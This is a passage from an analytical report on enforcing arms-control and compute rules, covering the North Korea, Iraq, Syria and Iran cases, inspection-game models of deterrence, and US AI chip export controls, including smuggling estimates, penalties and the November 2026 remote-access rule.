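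A later violator could infer from North Korea's case that the dangerous period is short. The strongest threat came in 1994, before North Korea had shown that it had a bomb. The sanctions came afterward, when they had to make it give up a bomb rather than keep it from getting one. Game theorists usually assume that an offender cannot commit itself in advance to breaking the law. *Commitment versus Flexibility*, a study of enforcement games, disputes this and models an offender that moves first, with the enforcer reacting. A nuclear test fits this model because it is a highly visible first move that cannot be undone.

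Koch and colleagues put most weight on unequal stakes. Kim Jong-il believed his regime's survival was in question and sought a temporary compromise only under military threat, while the United States moved from threats to inducements once it had signed the Agreed Framework. This resembles Press's view that observers judge threats by power and interests. North Korea could see what a war would do to Seoul, so it did not need to study how Washington had treated other states.

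### Iraq

The Security Council's threat against Iraq was about as severe as any it has made. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, Resolution 687 required it to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The ban on Iraqi oil exports would stay until Iraq had done so, and the ceasefire depended on Iraq accepting the terms.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq soon found a large nuclear weapons programme that the IAEA's routine visits before the war had missed. Iraq also denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

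Sanctions stayed in place throughout, with occasional air strikes, but support for them declined. Among the Council's five permanent members, only the United States and Britain insisted on full compliance, while others wanted to trade with Iraq again. More generally, Roberts writes, a violation that does not threaten a treaty's other members may not produce a coalition willing to punish it. East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq, and Middle Eastern states showed little in North Korea. He adds that reluctant governments find it easier to dispute the evidence with Washington than to help punish the violator.

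In December 1998, after Iraq had again obstructed the inspectors, American and British aircraft bombed it for four days in Operation Desert Fox. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. Koch and colleagues judge the operation counterproductive. They also report a complaint by Charles Duelfer, a senior official of the inspection commission, that the Council's inability to threaten force had crippled the inspections. These views are compatible, because inspectors need a threat of force to gain access but may lose that access when someone carries out the threat. In the terms used earlier, a response can raise r while lowering p, because the enforcer can no longer see what the violator does next.

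Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, while an invasion force was gathering in the region. The inspectors found no stockpiles, but the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The American survey team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not revived its nuclear programme.

So the heaviest penalty in any of these cases fell on Iraq, which by then had largely obeyed the ban on weapons but had broken its duty to account for them. This is the false-alarm problem on a very large scale. Iraq also had reason to think that obeying would gain it little, since the American secretary of state had said in 1997 that sanctions should not end merely because Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

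Other governments drew different conclusions from the invasion of Iraq. Libya gave up its weapons programmes nine months later, though it had been negotiating with Britain and the United States before the war began. North Korea said Iraq's fate proved the need for a powerful deterrent. Roberts had warned in 2001 that one failure to restore compliance might be seen as a special case but two could not. His two cases were North Korea, which went on to build a bomb, and Iraq, which was invaded although it did not have one.

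### Syria

President Obama said in August 2012 that the use or movement of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a "red line" and change his calculations about intervening, but he did not say what he would do. A year later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by the American government's count. United Nations inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used, and the United States prepared a strike.

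The United States did not carry out the strike. The British Parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress to authorise the strike but seemed likely to lose the vote. Russia then proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of the declared stockpile left the country in June 2014.

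Critics call this the classic unexecuted threat, and the dispute over whether it weakened American threats elsewhere is described earlier, in the discussion of reputation. It is harder to call it a failure of enforcement against Syria itself. A limited strike would not have removed the arsenal, and bombing the stores could have released the gas. A threat always includes a promise to hold back if the other side complies, so an enforcer that withholds punishment in exchange for compliance has kept its word. The bargain also depended on Syria and Russia believing a strike was at least possible.

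The arrangement later failed. Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons program, and international investigators attributed a series of later attacks to its forces. Many used chlorine, an industrial chemical that Syria did not have to surrender, and some used sarin. The UN Security Council had resolved in 2013 to impose measures if Syria broke the agreement, but Russia vetoed the attempt to do so in 2017. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an airbase after a sarin attack in April 2017, and struck again with Britain and France a year later.

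A later violator could conclude from Syria that small violations draw a weaker response than large ones. A sarin massacre nearly led to war with the United States, while years of smaller chlorine attacks mostly led to investigations. Schelling described this problem of small steps, and the disarmament deal made it worse by concentrating attention on the declared stockpile.

### Iran and the reversed veto

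Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. If Iran later broke the limits, new sanctions would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The governments that negotiated with Iran knew that Russia or China could easily block them. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, got around this with a procedure known as snapback.

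Any state still taking part in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was in significant breach. The old sanctions would then return automatically after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted.

| | Imposing new sanctions | Snapback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the Council votes on | Whether to impose sanctions | Whether to keep the old sanctions lifted |
| Effect of a veto, or of too few votes | No sanctions | The old sanctions return |

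A veto by Russia or China could therefore no longer help Iran, and a single Western veto was enough to restore the sanctions. This is a commitment device in Schelling's sense. It changes what happens when members disagree or do nothing, but it does not make any of them more willing to punish.

The procedure still depended on one human decision, because somebody had to give notice. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after it had abandoned the agreement, and nearly all the other members replied that it had lost the right. Britain, France and Germany did have the right, but held back for years after Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. They gave notice on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the option expired. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Nine members had voted against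 the resolution. That is the minimum needed to pass sanctions under the ordinary rules, but under those rules Russia or China would surely have vetoed them.

Snapback therefore moved the weak point in enforcement to governments' willingness to trigger it and apply the restored sanctions. The three European governments delayed partly because snapback restored all the sanctions at once, could be used only once, and would probably end what remained of the agreement. Russia and China also declared the restored sanctions void. Automatically restoring a legal duty does not ensure that other countries will carry it out, for example by having customs officers search ships.

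By then Iran had suffered a much harsher response. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The 2015 agreement allowed enrichment to only 3.67%, and a bomb needs 90%.

As in Iraq, the inspectors lost their access. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the board's vote, and inspectors were due there the following day. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the attacks prevented the visit and that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. In late 2025 inspectors returned to several sites that had not been bombed, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. A second war began on 28 February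 2026, and attacks hit nuclear facilities again.

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the agency reported on 13 November 2026 that it had visited the Bushehr power station in September but had no access to any other facility. It said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Libnanews rightly stresses that this is not evidence of diversion. Still, nobody outside Iran can now say where the 440 kilograms are, as inspectors could before the strikes.

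In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that when the agency's director general briefed the Council, Russia and China voted against putting the matter on the agenda. They lost by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. Either country could still veto new sanctions, and the snapback mechanism for reimposing sanctions despite a veto cannot be used again.

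Iran's enemies bombed it after it enriched uranium almost to weapons grade, while nobody attacked North Korea, which went on to build weapons. Other governments might reasonably conclude that stopping just short of a weapon is the worst position to be in. Iran's experience under the 2015 agreement also makes it harder to believe a promise that states that comply will be spared penalties. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits.

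### An inspection power that nobody uses

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Inspectors need to give only twelve hours' notice before arriving in the country. As snapback did, the convention requires a vote to block action rather than to authorize it. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it.

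No member is known to have requested one in almost thirty years.

On the favourable reading, the power to inspect suspect sites deters violations even when it isn't used. A state that knows a team could arrive anywhere within days may not build a secret plant at all. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) offers a framework for this effect, in which inspections raise the chance of detection and also change the value of evasion to the evader. An evader who has to plan for a visit may need smaller plants, better disguises or a slower schedule, even if inspectors never come.

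Deterrence cannot explain why a government does not demand an inspection of a state it believes is already cheating, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have repeatedly said they suspected violations. The United States has for years published findings that other members, including Russia, are breaking the convention. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018 and asked the treaty organisation to confirm the substance, but it did not ask for an inspection of any site in Russia. When reports of chlorine attacks in Syria followed the 2013 deal, the organisation set up a special fact-finding mission.

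States also have more ordinary reasons not to request a challenge inspection. The accuser has to name a place, which may reveal an intelligence source. The accused state can keep the team outside the disputed perimeter for up to 108 hours after it arrives in the country, and can then shield sensitive equipment from view. If the team finds nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused state can claim to be innocent. The accused state may also request an inspection of the accuser in return. If the team does find a violation, somebody has to decide how to respond, which is the question Iklé raised.

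Both readings are probably right, but for different states. The power may well deter members that nobody suspects, though this would leave no evidence. It seems to have lapsed as a tool against states that are suspected. Each year of disuse also makes a first request seem more like a grave accusation than a routine check. The IAEA's special inspections have fallen into similar disuse since North Korea refused one in 1993.

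### The inspection game

An inspection that requires an accusation is hard to start, so an inspector must also decide how often to inspect without any particular suspicion. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when American arms controllers commissioned studies of it, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the results.

In the simplest version, a state decides whether to violate a limit and an inspector decides whether to visit, each without knowing the other's choice. A visit always exposes a violation. As in the earlier examples, the state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 9 if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses 1 whenever it visits, whether or not it finds a violation, and loses 20 if a violation goes undetected.

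| | State complies | State violates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector visits | State 0, inspector −1 | State −9, inspector −1 |
| Inspector stays away | State 0, inspector 0 | State +1, inspector −20 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the state complies, and the inspector would do better to save the money. If the inspector never visits, the state violates, and the inspector would do better to visit. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

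The state is indifferent between complying and violating when the inspector visits 10% of the time, because a 90% chance of gaining 1 then balances a 10% chance of losing 9. The inspector loses 1 by visiting and 20 times the chance of a violation, on average, by not visiting, so it is indifferent when that chance is 5%. Inspections therefore run at 10% and violations at 5%, and the inspector loses 1 on average.

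If the penalty rises so that a caught violator loses 19 instead of 9, the state's violation rate stays at 5%, because it depends on the inspector's payoffs, which have not changed. The harsher penalty lets the inspector halve its inspection rate to 5%. The inspector's average loss is still 1, because the losses from violations it now misses offset what it saves on visits. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime, as *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) explains. He argued that, in equilibrium, a larger penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it.

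This result holds only if the inspector gains nothing from a bigger penalty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In that model, the share of passengers who travel without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves fare-dodging. The general model in Kolokoltsov and colleagues has the same feature. An inspector of weapons or data centres is unlikely to rely on fines for income, so Tsebelis's version fits better.

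Commitment changes the outcome much more than a bigger penalty does. Suppose the inspector announces that it will visit 11% of the time, and the state believes it. Violating is now worth 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 9, or −0.10, so the state complies. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 to 0.11, although it visits barely more often than before. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves for a class of such games that violations stop when the inspector commits to essentially the rate it would have used anyway, and credits the result to the mathematician Michael Maschler. With commitment, a larger penalty also becomes useful. If a caught violator loses 19, any announced rate above 5% is enough to deter the state.

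The commitment problem returns once it is clear that nobody is cheating, because the inspector has to keep visiting anyway. Each visit costs money and finds nothing, so a finance ministry will eventually propose cutting the programme. *Recursive Inspection Games* suggests scheduling visits with a "roulette wheel" or another random device whose odds outsiders can verify, which would make skipped visits visible. A lottery also avoids the implied accusation that has kept challenge inspections from being used, since a site's selection is not evidence against its owner.

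Avenhaus allows for false alarms by giving the inspector a test with adjustable strictness. A stricter setting catches more violators but also accuses more innocent states. The inspector announces the setting in advance, and the right one is just strict enough to make compliance worthwhile.

All of these versions assume that a caught violator is penalized. The four cases above give little support for that assumption, and the inspector usually doesn't decide the penalty. The IAEA inspects, but the Security Council and a few powerful governments decide what follows. To add their decision to the game, suppose a caught violation brings the penalty only with probability r, and otherwise does the inspector the same damage as an undetected one. The inspection rate that keeps the state indifferent is then 10% divided by r, and the violation rate that keeps the inspector indifferent is 5% divided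 by r.

| Share of caught violations punished (r) | Inspections | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10% | 5% |
| One in two | 20% | 10% |
| One in five | 50% | 25% |
| Fewer than one in ten | No rate deters | 100% |

Doubling the penalty leaves violations at 5%, but doubling r, the probability of a response to a detected violation, from one half to certainty cuts them from 10% to 5%. This is because a more reliable response makes each inspection more valuable to the inspector, while a harsher penalty affects only the state. If r falls below 5%, a visit saves the inspector less than it costs, so the inspector has no reason to go even when it is sure of finding a violation.

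## United States chip export controls: detection and penalties

Unlike the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United States government both looks for violations of its controls on AI chips and punishes them, and it can punish a company within its reach without another country's vote. The controls date from October 2022 and have a longer record of violations and penalties than any other rules on AI compute.

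Fines rose steeply in 2025 and early 2026, but the largest were for sales of chip-making tools and design software. The government has mostly charged individuals in cases involving AI chips, and hundreds of thousands of these chips have probably reached China anyway.

### What the controls forbid and who enforces them

Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence to export chips above a set performance level to China. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later by covering weaker chips, changing the measure of performance, and extending licence requirements to 43 countries, partly to stop buyers from routing goods through middlemen. In April 2025 the department also restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay under the earlier limits, but it lifted that restriction in July.

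The rules also apply to Chinese companies abroad, so a firm in Singapore whose parent company is in Beijing needs a licence just as its parent would. The government also keeps a separate blacklist, the Entity List. Anyone supplying American goods to a company on the list needs a licence, which the government usually refuses.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, decides on licences, checks buyers and imposes administrative penalties, including fines and denial orders that cut a company off from American exports. The Justice Department prosecutes wilful violations as crimes, which carry up to 20 years in prison.

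Diverted chips usually pass through a company in a country where the first sale is legal. That company says the servers containing them are for its own use, then passes them on, often through other intermediaries, until someone ships them into China. Each extra company makes it easier for the original seller to say it did not know where the chips were going. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so brokers there can advertise.

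### How much BIS can see

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to a summary of its annual report by Mondaq, a legal news service. In an end-use check, an official verifies that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be. Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for each advance check. These figures cover all controlled exports, not only AI chips.

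Officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS had about a dozen such officers in 2024, so each would have made about 135 checks a year. Inspectors also see only what is in the building on the day they visit. The accused in the largest AI-server case so far allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits (BISI, *AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026).

Nobody has counted the chips that reached China in violation of the export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The central figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

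Epoch AI, a research organisation, made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of sellers in the Chinese market by the likely volume each handled, then added an allowance for chips that bypassed the open market. This gave 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the two simulations to produce the combined figure.

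Two cases make up almost nine tenths of the alleged total under the first method. The servers in the Super Micro prosecution account for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the chips apparently missing from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for about 111,000. No court has yet established either figure.

The share of smuggling that comes to light matters even more. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but one of its notes gives 10% to 60%. This share is close to the detection probability p in the deterrence formula, but it also includes cases that only journalists have found. Because the 25% figure is an assumption, it is not evidence that BIS misses three quarters of violations.

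CNAS (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers described their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 chips and listings of individual cards averaged 400.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
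| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk projected its figure from CNAS's, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers largely from CNAS.

Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries record goods in transit. C4ADS (2026) counted only chips explicitly mentioned in six months of government records, and concluded that its total almost certainly understates the problem.

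### What the penalties were for

Penalties for all export-control violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. The 2025 total consisted of $108 million in administrative penalties and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. In fiscal 2025, BIS investigations led to 65 convictions of people and companies.

One case accounts for much of the rise. In July 2025 BIS fined Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, $95 million for supplying listed Chinese organisations that BIS linked to nuclear weapons work. The fine made up 88% of the year's administrative penalties. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, which brought its combined penalties above $140 million. The sales took place between 2015 and 2021, before any controls on AI chips existed.

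The other corporate cases also concern goods used to make chips. Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, settled for about $1.5 million over supplies to a plant of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chip-making machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million, the second-largest stand-alone administrative penalty BIS has imposed.

The government has relied more on prosecutors with AI chips. In November 2026, the Departments of Justice and Commerce jointly reported seventeen defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration (Department of Justice, 2026).

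- The Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025. According to the plea deal, 1,776 of its H100 chips are believed to have reached China.
- Prosecutors brought further cases in 2025 over ALX Solutions in California and Janford Realtor in Florida. Epoch AI attributes about 1,600 H100s to ALX and 400 older A100 chips to Janford.
- In March 2026 agents arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors accuse him and two others of sending about $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia that passed most of them on to China. The indictment specifically traces $510 million of servers to China, and the charges are unproven.
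- Later that month prosecutors announced another case, over an alleged $170 million scheme.

A company deciding whether to smuggle AI chips learns little from the $324 million and more from the six investigations, because they concern the same goods and the same kind of buyer. A fine for design software sold a decade ago is a much weaker signal to that company than a neighbour's fine was to a paper mill.

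### The limit on fines

Between 2020 and 2022, Applied Materials sent about $126 million worth of ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly, and the subsidiary supplied them to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction or about $375,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The $252 million penalty was therefore the most BIS could impose.

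To apply the deterrence formula, set the value of an illegal sale at 1, so that the maximum fine is 2, and let g be the gain from the sale. If the violator pays the fine but keeps the gain, p × r must reach g/2. If it also loses the gain, for example through forfeiture, p × r need only reach g/(g + 2).

| Gain as a share of the sale's value | Share of violations to punish if the violator keeps the gain | Share to punish if it also loses the gain |
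| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 15% | 13% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% |

The first row shows a plausible profit margin for an established manufacturer. The other rows fit smugglers better, since smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A middleman who pays the manufacturer's price would gain 50% to 100% of it, before smuggling costs.

Epoch AI's central assumption is that the authorities detect a quarter of violations. At that rate, if violators keep their gains, the maximum fine can deter a company with a 30% margin only if BIS imposes it for at least 60% of detected violations. If the gain is 50%, BIS must impose it for every detected violation. If the gain is 100%, even that is not enough, because the legal limit on fines is too low, however determined BIS is.

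Delay weakens the fine further. Applied Materials paid about five years after its shipments began. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a fine of twice the sale's value paid after five years is equivalent to a fine of 1.24 times that value today. The share of violations that must be punished to deter them then rises from 15% to 24% at a 30% profit margin, and from 50% to 81% when the gain equals the value of the sale.

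Besides fining Applied Materials $252 million, BIS ordered a denial of its export privileges but suspended the order, so the ban takes effect only if the company breaks the terms. Because Applied Materials sells most of its machines abroad, a ban would cost it far more than the fine. But a ban would also hurt American industry and every chipmaker that depends on those machines, so the company has some reason to doubt that BIS would activate it.

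BIS carried out such a threat in April 2018, when it activated a suspended ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which soon had to halt its main operations. President Trump intervened on the company's behalf after an appeal from China's president, and in July the government lifted the ban in exchange for $1 billion and new management. Other companies could conclude that BIS is willing to activate a ban, but that a sufficiently important company may be able to negotiate an end to one.

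### Prison and delay

Fines are capped, but the threat of prison could deter individual employees even if the chance of conviction is fairly low. An employee who arranges illegal sales may receive only a bonus, a tiny part of the company's gain, but can lose years of freedom. The maximum fine matters little to someone in that position. The arrest of a founder also gives other executives a reason to question suspicious orders.

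Criminal liability is less of a threat to people outside the United States. Someone who runs a shell company in Asia may keep most of the resale profit and never enter American jurisdiction. Prosecutors must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused knowingly broke the law, which is hard when the chips have passed through several companies with plausible paperwork. Applied Materials paid the largest possible administrative fine, but prosecutors brought no criminal case against it.

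Criminal cases can also slow the administrative response, as happened with Megaspeed. Commerce opened an investigation into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead. Commerce paused its inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

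Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection. By then the press had covered a scandal over Megaspeed's ties to Nvidia for two weeks, and the Treasury secretary had publicly complained that the company was still not listed. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that these were the first additions to the list since October 2025, and that the administration had held off listing more than 100 other companies to avoid tension with Beijing. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

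The listing does not establish what happened to the chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the official notice refers to a "significant risk" of diversion but does not claim that any took place. No charges against Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November.

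Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A more innocent explanation is that a public sanction can warn suspects and complicate a prosecution. The government did act in June 2025, and if Nvidia's refusal to sell held, the most important supply had already stopped. But other smugglers could see little of this at the time, only that a large company under suspicion stayed off the list for more than a year. In the Super Micro case, too, BIS stopped shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public.

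### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

To be deterred by a penalty, a company also has to know what the rule is. On 31 May 2026, BIS published guidance confirming that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is in China, wherever the buyer is. BIS described this as a reminder of a requirement in force since November 2023, but some officials in the same administration reportedly thought their own decisions had suspended it.

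The confusion began with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to limit chip exports worldwide. The rule also moved the existing requirement for Chinese subsidiaries to a different part of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal or replace it. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) explains that some companies then asked whether the subsidiary requirement had lapsed too. Chinese firms' subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences on the assumption that it had. An anonymous memo making this argument circulated in Washington two days before the guidance appeared.

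BIS has the stronger legal argument, at least on what companies could have known. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a legal summary of the May 2025 announcement, already noted that the older controls remained and required licences for companies with a parent in China. A careful exporter could have reached the same conclusion.

If BIS is right that the requirement never lapsed, every unlicensed sale to a subsidiary during that year was a violation, and BIS must now punish the sellers or excuse them. Excusing them because the rules were confusing may do little harm to its reputation, since the confusion has ended. Its reputation could suffer more if it insisted that the law had always been clear and still penalised nobody.

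### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could own the chips and sell computing time to a customer in China, so that no chip crossed the Chinese border. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity in this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

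On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule restricting the supply of advanced chips to foreign data centres. Sellers need a licence if they know the data centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule was to take effect on publication, which was then scheduled for 19 November.

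The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of speed that also accounts for numerical precision. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, would exceed it. The limit does not cap total compute. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over a year.

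To address physical smuggling, the rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. For those exempt recipients, monthly reports must name the parties, the destination, and the model and number of chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out. Commerce also threatens import restrictions and blacklisting where countries tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

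BIS could not check who uses the chips with its own staff. An inspector can count the chips in a building but cannot see who is renting them, and a customer may be a local company with a hidden Chinese owner. The rule therefore puts most of the work on sellers. A chip supplier must obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

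This presumption is the strongest part of the rule. Investigators ordinarily have to show that a seller knew where its chips would end up, so sellers benefit from not asking. Under the new rule, missing information counts against the seller, much as deadlock in the Security Council counted against Iran under snapback. The presumption does not help when a data centre supplies complete but false records, and sellers with revenue at stake may not look hard for flaws. One broker told reporters that his $120 million order had prompted Nvidia staff to carry out an on-site inspection, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

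The five-country requirement is easier to check because it concerns physical shipments. Monthly reports would let BIS compare the chips a company received with the chips an inspector finds, which is how the Megaspeed discrepancy was discovered. The comparison works only if an inspector visits, and a single data centre of the size Megaspeed used can hold tens of thousands of chips.

BIS's legal power to regulate rentals is also in some doubt. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had lobbied for a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS's announcement describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the firm takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies. A data centre that expects a court to strike the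 rule down, or the next officials to lose interest in it, has less reason to give up a large customer.

As with subsidiaries, BIS maintains that part of the ban was already in force. It now interprets a 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China as having covered data centres that mainly serve Chinese companies. Few in the industry had understood it that way. If BIS is right, some of the largest data centres in Southeast Asia have been operating illegally for years, and BIS could not realistically punish them all. It is giving existing services 90 days to obtain licences, which suggests that it mainly wants them to comply from now on.

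### Severe penalties and missed diversion

Solid evidence supports the view that enforcement has become severe. BIS imposed the largest fine the law allowed on a leading American company, prosecutors charged the co-founder of a major server maker, and the annual penalty total rose about twentyfold. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) argues that companies therefore have a greater need for effective compliance programmes, although government training and outreach have slowed. An established American manufacturer would be reckless to assume that BIS will leave a detected violation unpunished.

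The opposing case is that most smugglers never face that decision. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while penalties were rising. This does not show that the penalties failed, because the H20 restriction made smuggling more profitable in mid-2025, many of the penalties punished other conduct, and the Super Micro arrest came only in March 2026. If the prosecutions deter smuggling, the effect should appear in estimates for 2026 and later.

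Both views can be correct because they concern different violators. For a large American supplier, r is now fairly high, and investigators can reach its records and employees. For a short-lived reseller abroad, p is low, and r may be low even after detection because American prosecutors cannot easily arrest its owner. More fines on large suppliers will do little to stop such resellers, except by making suppliers more careful about whom they sell to, which is the effect the November rule relies on.

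The rule may also make smuggling more tempting. Chinese companies had less need to smuggle advanced chips while they could rent them abroad. If the rule stops those rentals, smuggled chips will be worth more, and deterring smuggling will require a higher chance of punishment.

Bills before Congress could raise the fines. If violators keep their gains, doubling the cap to four times the transaction value would halve the share of violations that must be punished to deter them. For a gain equal to the value of the sale, that share would fall from 50% to 25%. An enforcer that detects a quarter of violations could just reach 25% if it punished every one it detected. If the true detection rate is 10%, the low end of Epoch AI's range, even the doubled fine would be too small.

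## United States compute rules withdrawn or suspended by the government

In November 2026, BIS restricted foreign data centres and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had told its staff not to enforce eighteen months earlier. A company deciding whether to obey an American compute rule therefore has to estimate how long the rule will last, as well as the chances of detection and punishment.

Since January 2025, the government has revoked one rule on compute, declined to enforce another, relaxed a third in exchange for a share of the sales revenue, and suspended a fourth as part of a trade truce with China.

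### The duty to report large training runs

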